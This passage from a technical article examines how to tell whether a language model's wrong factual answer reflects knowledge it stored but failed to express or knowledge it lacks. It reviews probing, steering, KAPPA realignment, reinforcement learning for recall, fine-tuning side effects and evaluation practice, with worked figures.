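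A small classifier scored each option from the model's hidden states, and the highest-scoring option counted as the classifier's choice. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, first for the model's own answers and then for the classifier.

| Model | Web facts in the training data | Later events, RealTime QA | Later events, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 70.1 / 83.2 | 33.9 / 34.6 | 32.9 / 52.9 |
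| 13B | 74.3 / 84.4 | 38.2 / 27.9 | 36.4 / 48.6 |
| 32B | 80.2 / 86.2 | 43.6 / 40.6 | 43.8 / 59.5 |

*LUMOS* reports figures of 28 to 60 percent for events that happened after the models' training ended, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The paper does not present these figures as false-positive rates, but they can serve as rough ones. On the Wikipedia questions, the classifier beat the models' own answers by 12 to 20 points. Anyone who used that gap to measure hidden knowledge would credit the models with knowing about those later events.

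The wording of the options, or general knowledge about what tends to happen, probably gave away many answers. The models' own scores were also above 25 percent. Part of the classifier's lead comes from the scoring, since the models' figures average 11 answers, most of them sampled at random, while the classifier makes a single best choice. The same clues could still inflate a probe's score on facts that really were in the training data, so they remain a problem for diagnosis.

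Suppose half of a model's wrong answers are knowledge-suppressed and half are knowledge-absent, and a probe ranks the right answer first in 80 percent of the suppressed cases. If it also does so in 60 percent of the absent cases, then a case where the right answer ranks first has only a 57 percent chance of being knowledge-suppressed. If that false-positive rate were 5 percent, the chance would be 94 percent.

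Another approach is to test probes on statements about invented subjects, which no model has any basis for judging. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) did this in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, using statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They tested 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters with three kinds of probe trained only on true and false statements. The probes could abstain when the evidence was weak, yet they often labelled the invented statements true or false with confidence. The paper gives no single rate for this error. The result is another reason to compare candidates instead of relying on a single high score.

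They also trained a probe to recognise a third class, statements that the model has no basis for classing as true or false, and found that this class has its own signal in the hidden states. If the signal also appeared for real facts that a model had never seen, it could be direct evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, which would be much better than inferring this from a failed probe. But names like "Staakess" look odd, and the probe may be detecting the oddness, in which case an obscure but real bus might not trigger it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that nobody can guarantee that an invented name is absent from training data that outsiders can't inspect, so it treats such statements as unfamiliar claims instead of a direct test of absence.

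A cleaner test would use the same facts before and after a model learns them. The 150 invented facts that Davidson and colleagues taught their models would work well. Before fine-tuning, the probe's false-positive rate is the share of questions on which it ranks the "right" answer first. After fine-tuning, its detection rate is the same share, measured only on questions that the model answers correctly under at least one prompt and fails under another. Removing a known fact from a model could also work, but only if the procedure erased the fact and didn't just stop the model from stating it.

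### From trained errors to ordinary recall failures

The 89 percent recovery rate is probably too optimistic for ordinary recall failures. Fine-tuning had just trained the models repeatedly on right answers as well as wrong ones, so they probably represented the right answers strongly. A model that ordinarily fails to recall the maker of an obscure bus may have seen that fact only a few times and learned it only weakly.

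The datasets most like factual recall are among the least informative. It was hard to fine-tune the models to give Bob's wrong answers about capitals and authors, so the floor and ceiling were close together. For hard questions about authors, both were 0.64, so there was no gap to recover. Questions about whether a city lies in the northern hemisphere gave a usable result, and the best method recovered 91 percent of the gap, but answering them requires only rough knowledge of where a city is.

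The results also depended on how the team built in the errors. On the hardest transfer test, the best method recovered 76 percent when fine-tuning made small, restricted changes to the weights and 69 percent when it could change all of them. For Mistral 7B, average recovery across methods fell from 63 to 41 percent when the prompts varied in style and structure.

A more important difference may be the cause of the error. In the trained models, a name in the prompt selects between two answers, and the model seems to compute both whichever name appears. When a model answers "BMW" instead of "Volvo Buses", it may not retrieve the right answer at all until someone proposes it. The tests with Alice and Bob also give the model a proposed answer to judge, so they support using probes to score candidate answers, but they are much weaker evidence about whether the right answer was present when the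 model was answering on its own.

Results from models with built-in errors should carry over best to errors caused by the prompt, where the model answers correctly under other conditions. Even among these errors, probes trained on neutral statements did little better than guessing on sycophantic answers. If a probe fails on models with built-in errors, researchers shouldn't rely on it for ordinary models. If it succeeds, its detection rate is still an optimistic estimate of how well it would do on ordinary models.

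To imitate the Volvo case more closely, a researcher could take a model that reliably names a product's maker and train it on text about a more famous product with the same name until it usually named the wrong maker. Before testing the probe, the researcher would need to check that the model could still name the right maker when the question was worded differently, because the new training might have overwritten the fact.

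## Choosing between teaching the fact and changing how it is elicited

Once the tests suggest why the model answered wrongly, a developer can either teach the model the fact or improve **elicitation**. Elicitation is any way of getting a model to use knowledge it already has, such as prompting, calibration, reasoning or light fine-tuning.

| Diagnosis | Typical evidence | Try first | If that fails |
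|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated output | Output scores rank the answers well, but the model gives one verdict too often | A new threshold or a few worked examples | Reasoning before the answer |
| Misaligned readout | The probe ranks the answers well and the best output score doesn't | Other answer labels, then realigning the hidden states | Fine-tuning on similar questions |
| Stored but not recalled | The right answer appears under some prompts or in some samples | Reasoning or a better prompt | Reinforcement learning for recall |
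| Half-learned | The model recognises the right answer but never produces it | More training on varied statements of the fact | Retrieval |
| Absent | Every test fails, though the same tests succeed on questions the model gets right | Retrieval | Training on the fact, or abstention |

A new threshold helps only with verdicts such as YES and NO, because it can't change how candidate answers are ranked. Villuri and colleagues predict that fixing a misaligned readout requires access to the model's internals. Changing the answer labels is still worth trying first, because it takes little effort and using arbitrary letters as labels reversed the score of one of their models.

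A model may recognise the right answer both when it has only half-learned a fact and when it has stored the fact but fails to recall it, so the two cases can look alike. In practice, they differ in whether the model ever produces the answer, for example after reasoning or when the prompt contains the passage that preceded the fact in the training data. If it does, teaching the fact again is probably unnecessary.

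### Does the diagnosis predict which remedy works?

A prompt that helps a model use what it knows should correct many errors where the knowledge is suppressed and few where it is absent. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Its procedure, WACK (wrong answers despite correct knowledge), sorts questions by the model's behaviour and doesn't need a probe.

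They drew 30,000 short-answer questions from each of two benchmarks, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. After three worked examples, the model answered each question six times, once using its top-scoring tokens and five times with some randomness. They assumed the model knew the fact if all six answers were right and lacked it if all six were wrong. They excluded questions with mixed results, about 5 percent of the total.

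They then asked the known questions again under four altered prompts. One asked for truthful answers. Another framed the request around a persona, such as a bartender or a grandmother. A third contained typos and a story about a student who only needs to pass a test. The last included three wrong answers to other questions. The models got 4 to 24 percent of the questions wrong, after answering each of them correctly six times.

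As a remedy, the team added one sentence telling the model to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text. They tested it on 500 errors of each kind where they had that many. The table gives the range across the three models and two benchmarks.

| Altered prompt | Errors on known questions | Corrected, when the model knew | Corrected, when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for truthful answers | 4–12% | 17–34% | 1.6–2.4% |
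| Persona | 4–13% | 21–35% | 1.6–3.2% |
| Student who only needs to pass | 4–14% | 17–28% | 0.8–2.4% |
| Three wrong examples | 11–24% | 9–51% | 1.2–2.8% |

The worst result for known facts (9 percent) is well above the best result for unknown ones (3.2 percent), so the diagnosis predicts whether this remedy will work. Simhi and colleagues attribute the few corrections among unknown facts to questions they had misclassified.

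But the design favours a prompt remedy. Changing the prompt caused every error on a known question, so restoring the original prompt would fix it. An error that persists under every ordinary wording, as the BMW answer might, could be much harder to correct by changing the prompt. Oddly, the altered prompt and the corrective sentence in the first row make nearly the same request, yet the altered prompt produced the errors and the corrective sentence removed up to a third of them. Perhaps any change of wording gives the model another chance at a question it usually gets right. A neutral sentence of the same length would have been a useful control.

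The label "unknown" is also too broad, because six wrong answers don't show that the model lacks the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovers 40 to 65 percent of the facts that models store but can't recall directly. The corrective sentence helped little in the unknown group, but another remedy might have helped more.

Simhi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on the hidden states to separate correct answers, errors on known facts and errors on unknown facts. The classifiers were 60 to 70 percent accurate after the three wrong examples and about 50 percent accurate under the milder prompts, compared with 33 percent for guessing. The hidden states therefore carry some information about which kind of error the model made, but too little to reliably choose a remedy for each question.

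### Steering along a truth direction

If better prompts fail, a developer with access to the model's internals can change the hidden states directly. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, did this with attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. They trained a probe on the output of every head in LLaMA 7B, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was 83 percent accurate. They kept the heads with the most accurate probes and found a truth direction for each.

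While the model writes its answer, the method replaces the output x of each chosen head with

x + α · σ · θ

Here θ is the head's truth direction, σ is the standard deviation of its outputs along that direction, and α sets the strength. The method repeats this for every token. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5 to 65.1 percent.

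TruthfulQA accepts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can improve its score by saying less. The gain therefore doesn't mean that steering recovered the right answer to a third of the questions. For this reason, Li and colleagues also measured how informative the answers were, and found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness that depends on α. The gains on three other datasets were smaller.

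The added vector is also the same for every question. It may make a model less likely to repeat myths, but it contains nothing about who makes a particular bus, so the later layers would still have to supply the name. Ying and colleagues later found that their truth directions had almost no effect where the model already favoured the wrong answer. Steering is therefore more likely to correct a general habit, such as repeating popular misconceptions, than to supply one fact that the model can't recall.

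### Realigning knowledge and prediction

KAPPA, the method from *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, calculates a different change for each question. It compares the scores of the study's two probes, one for the right option and one for the model's choice, on the same hidden state h. For a single option, and leaving out the constants, the new hidden state is

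h′ = h + w_pred · (w_know·h − w_pred·h) / (w_pred·w_pred)

The term in brackets is the knowledge score minus the prediction score, and the formula makes the smallest change to h that closes this difference. For example, if h = (1, 2), w_pred = (2, 0) and w_know = (0, 3), the prediction score is 2 and the knowledge score is 6. Dividing the difference of 4 by w_pred·w_pred = 4 gives 1, so we add w_pred once and get h′ = (3, 2), which raises the prediction score to 6. The full method does this for all the options at once, usually over several layers.

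How much KAPPA helps varies a lot between models. On TruthfulQA, its best setting closed 86 percent of the accuracy gap between Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the knowledge probe. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it raised accuracy from 58.8 to 64.1 percent, only a quarter of the way to the probe's 80.1 percent. The probe identified the right option about equally well in both models, but turning that information into answers was much harder in Qwen.

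KAPPA also depends on labelled examples of the right kind of question. Probes trained on one dataset often helped little on another, although some transferred between datasets that need similar skills. When Qwen wrote its own answers to TruthfulQA without seeing options, KAPPA raised accuracy only from 41.7 to 44.2 percent, and on maths problems accuracy fell slightly, from 91.6 to 90.7 percent. Realignment looks most useful for a recurring type of multiple-choice question with tempting wrong options, where the probe's accuracy exceeded the model's by the most.

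### Training a model to recall what it has stored

Reinforcement learning samples several answers from a model, scores them and makes the better ones more likely. Developers mostly use it to improve reasoning, but *Beyond Reasoning* (Yang, Zang and colleagues, 2026) used it to improve direct recall in models that had to answer without reasoning first. An answer earned a reward only if a larger model judged it correct. The team removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so the models couldn't have learned the tested answers during this training.

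Accuracy rose by about 27 percent on average, in relative terms, across three models and four benchmarks. The gains were largest on Natural Questions, where ordinary fine-tuning on the right answers had almost no effect:

| Model | Before | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.2% | 29.5% | 46.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.8% | 25.4% | 36.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21.4% | 23.7% | 34.1% |

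A Qwen model with 72 billion parameters improved by a similar amount, from 34.6 to 49.6 percent, so the effect isn't limited to small models.

Before training, the team sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among the questions a model initially failed, it answered correctly after training about 84 percent of those whose right answer had appeared at least 65 times in the samples, and about 52 percent of those whose right answer had appeared 9 to 16 times. It also answered correctly 6 to 13 percent of those whose right answer had never appeared. An answer with a 1 percent chance per sample has a 28 percent chance of never appearing in 128 samples, so some of the answers that never appeared may have been only moderately rare.

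Yang and colleagues conclude that training made the models more likely to give answers they already stored, rather than adding new facts. Their evidence is that the original models could usually reach the same answers within 256 samples. This fits their conclusion, but 256 attempts also give a model many chances to guess. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, raise the same doubt about their own results. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to reason its way to answers, and its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 60.1 to 70.0 percent. But its reasoning didn't look better. Often it gave the right answer earlier, and sometimes it seemed to guess more accurately.

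Neither method helped much on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions. Ma and Hewitt's model went from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, while Yang and colleagues' models started at 4 to 5 percent and showed no meaningful gain. Reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reward, so it can't do much when a model almost never produces one.

### Supplying a fact that is missing

**Retrieval** looks up a relevant document and puts it in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, and the developer can update the documents when the facts change. It works whether the model lacks the fact or can't recall it, so it is a good choice when the diagnosis is uncertain. But the search can return the wrong document. A search for "B58" could easily return pages about BMW's engine, which would reinforce the association that caused the error.

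A developer can put the fact into the weights through continued pretraining, which resumes next-token training on new text. The text has to state the fact in many ways. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) cites an experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li in which adding paraphrases raised memorisation of biographical facts from 9.7 to 96.6 percent. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compared repeating one sentence with training on restatements, question–answer pairs and implications of the same fact. Repetition left a large accuracy gap on questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others, and varied examples narrowed that gap to 3 or 4 percentage points.

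Most organisations have too few documents to provide such variety. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that standard continued pretraining works badly on small collections, and proposes using a model to write a larger, more diverse set of texts from them. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) describes earlier work in which each doubling of the amount of synthetic text raised accuracy by about the same number of points. It also suggests that synthetic questions may teach a model to use facts as well as store them. Half-learned facts probably need the same kind of training, but less of it, since Davidson and colleagues found that most of their models went from recognising a fact to stating it with further training.

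The remaining choice is **abstention**, where the model says it doesn't know. This suits facts that the model lacks and no reliable document states. But a model trained to abstain might still answer "BMW". Cheang and colleagues trained a Llama model to refuse, and it rarely did so when a strong association misled it.

### How teaching new facts damages old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how adding facts by fine-tuning on question–answer pairs affects the facts a model already has. They classed a fact as unknown to Google's PaLM 2 if the model never gave it under ten different prompts, with 16 sampled answers and one top-scoring answer per prompt. They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of known and unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

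The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it began to get more of the other questions wrong. A simple equation describes the result well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K − 8.3 · U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has fitted, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half unknown, the equation gives 40.6 percent when the model has fitted all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4 percent once it has fitted the unknown ones too.

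Stopping after 5 to 10 passes through the data avoided most of the damage, because the model had fitted few unknown facts by then. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56 percent of the test questions it had previously got right every time. The best training set consisted of facts for which the model's top-scoring answer was right under some prompts and wrong under others. Training on these gave 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for facts it always got right, so they are the ones to use when the aim is better elicitation.

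*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer open models and looked for the cause. In its main example, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model until it learned 8,000 unknown facts lowered its accuracy on known facts outside the training set by about 15 percentage points, while training on known facts alone didn't lower it.

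They then taught models invented facts and varied the names. Names that resemble real ones, such as "Bergadena" for a city in Greece, caused forgetting that grew sharply with the number of facts. Random codes such as "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million facts. So the forgetting comes mainly from new facts that overlap with stored ones, not from limited capacity. A new bus called B58 is close to the worst case because its name already belongs to something else.

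The remedy that worked best was **self-distillation**. A copy of the model, frozen after one pass of training on known facts, serves as a reference, and further training minimises

L = L_task + λ · L_distill

L_task measures how badly the model predicts the training answers, L_distill measures how far its output probabilities have moved from the frozen copy's, and λ sets the balance between them. With the distillation term, the model lost about 2 points on known facts instead of 15 and learned nearly as many new facts. Updating only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model learned just 1 percent of the new ones. Learning so few new facts is a drawback for teaching, but it suits elicitation, where the developer wants to change how the model answers without adding facts.

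*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) proposes a simpler approach, mixing in a few known facts late in training. Training on facts that the model holds only weakly is also risky. *PRISM* (2026) describes work by Ghosal and others in which fine-tuning on such facts made models ignore the subject of a question and give generic but plausible answers, even when they had stored the relevant knowledge. Trying to teach a model facts can therefore create new cases where it fails to express what it knows.

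These results seem to conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, who found that the most useful training questions were ones the model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. Training on those questions alone produced 83 percent of the full gain. The results probably differ because fine-tuning makes the model imitate an answer whether or not it has any basis for it, while reinforcement learning rewards only answers the model has produced itself. Reinforcement learning therefore can't teach an answer the model never finds. Questions that look unknown are risky for fine-tuning but can be useful for reinforcement learning.

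### How many flagged cases are real

The value of a diagnosis also depends on how common suppressed failures are. Suppose a test on 1,000 wrong answers flags 70 percent of the suppressed failures and mistakenly flags 10 percent of the absent ones.

| Share suppressed | Suppressed and flagged | Absent but flagged | Flagged cases that are suppressed | Unflagged cases that are suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
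| 5% | 35 | 95 | 35 of 130 (27%) | 15 of 870 (2%) |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 140 of 220 (64%) | 60 of 780 (8%) |
| 80% | 560 | 20 | 560 of 580 (97%) | 240 of 420 (57%) |

All three shares are realistic. Simhi and colleagues found that errors on known facts made up between 5 and 27 percent of all errors, depending on the model, benchmark and prompt. Calderon and colleagues tested frontier models on Wikipedia facts and found that at least four in five failures without reasoning involved a fact the model had stored. With a share that high, a flag is nearly always right, but most of the unflagged failures also involve stored facts.

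A developer can estimate the share from the proportion of failures that the test flags, f:

share suppressed = (f − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10)

The estimate is 20 percent if the test flags 220 of 1,000 and 5 percent if it flags 130. When the share is low, a small error in the false-positive rate can change the estimate substantially. If the true rate were 12 percent instead of 10, the same 130 flags would imply a share of only 1.7 percent.

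Sometimes it's better to skip the diagnosis. Suppose a corrective prompt fixes 30 percent of failures where the knowledge is suppressed and 2 percent of those where it is absent, roughly as in WACK. In the batch with 20 percent suppressed, using the prompt on all 1,000 questions fixes 76 of them, while using it only on the 220 flagged questions fixes about 44. If the prompt adds little compute and doesn't spoil right answers, the developer should use it on every question. Diagnosis is worth doing when the remedy takes a lot of compute or has side effects, as training does.

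### What a wrong choice costs

If a developer assumes that a model lacks a fact it knows but fails to express, the result depends on the remedy. Retrieval will usually still give the right answer. Training on the fact again mostly wastes effort, and it may fix that one fact without fixing the general problem with recall. Having the model abstain loses an answer it could have given.

Treating an absent fact as suppressed is usually worse for the user. If a model lacks a fact, encouraging it to answer can only lead it to guess or infer. Calderon and colleagues found that models could reason their way to answers about some facts they showed no sign of storing, and they warn that relying on such answers may promote false ones. Worse, a developer who includes absent facts in a fine-tuning set meant to improve elicitation may damage the model's knowledge of other facts.

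How cautious to be depends on the harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, and saying "I don't know" does neither, then answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 80 percent likely to be right. A flag from the test above leaves that likelihood far below 80 percent, since changing how a fact is elicited may fail even when the fact is suppressed. In a high-stakes setting, an uncertain case should go to retrieval or abstention.

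### Checking the remedy on held-out questions

Before choosing a remedy, the developer should set aside some of the diagnosed failures for testing. These must be split by fact, because two differently worded questions can be about the same fact. To find such pairs, Yang and colleagues searched for test questions similar in meaning to a training question, then had a language model decide whether both were about the same fact.

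The test set should include both failures diagnosed as absent knowledge and failures diagnosed as suppressed knowledge. If the remedy corrects both kinds equally often, the diagnosis isn't helping to choose it. A third group should receive a neutral change or a second attempt, because a model that gets a question right in 30 percent of its samples will be right about 30 percent of the time when asked again after a failure, without any remedy.

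The test should also include questions that the model already answers correctly. Suppose the model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, and the remedy fixes 10 percent of its errors but spoils 5 percent of its right answers. The model gains 40 right answers and loses 30, for a net gain of 10, so testing only on the questions it got wrong would overstate the improvement fourfold.

Scoring can also make recall seem to improve. Ma and Hewitt's model gained 27 points on TriviaQA when they required an exact match with the reference answer, but 10 when they accepted longer answers that contained it. Most of the 27-point gain probably came from tidier answers rather than better recall. A language model can judge answers by meaning instead, but someone should check its judgments by hand before and after training. Yang and colleagues did this for 200 answers, and their judge accepted none that the human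 annotators rejected.

To separate recall from better guessing, the developer can add questions about events after the model's training data ends. If a method meant to improve recall also raises accuracy on these questions, part of its gain on other questions comes from better guessing.

After teaching the model a fact, the developer should check that it can state the fact in new wordings, answer the reverse question and use the fact together with others. The developer should also retest facts with similar names or subjects, because new training is most likely to damage those. For example, if the model was taught that Volvo Buses makes the B58, the developer should ask it about other Volvo buses and about BMW's B58 engine.
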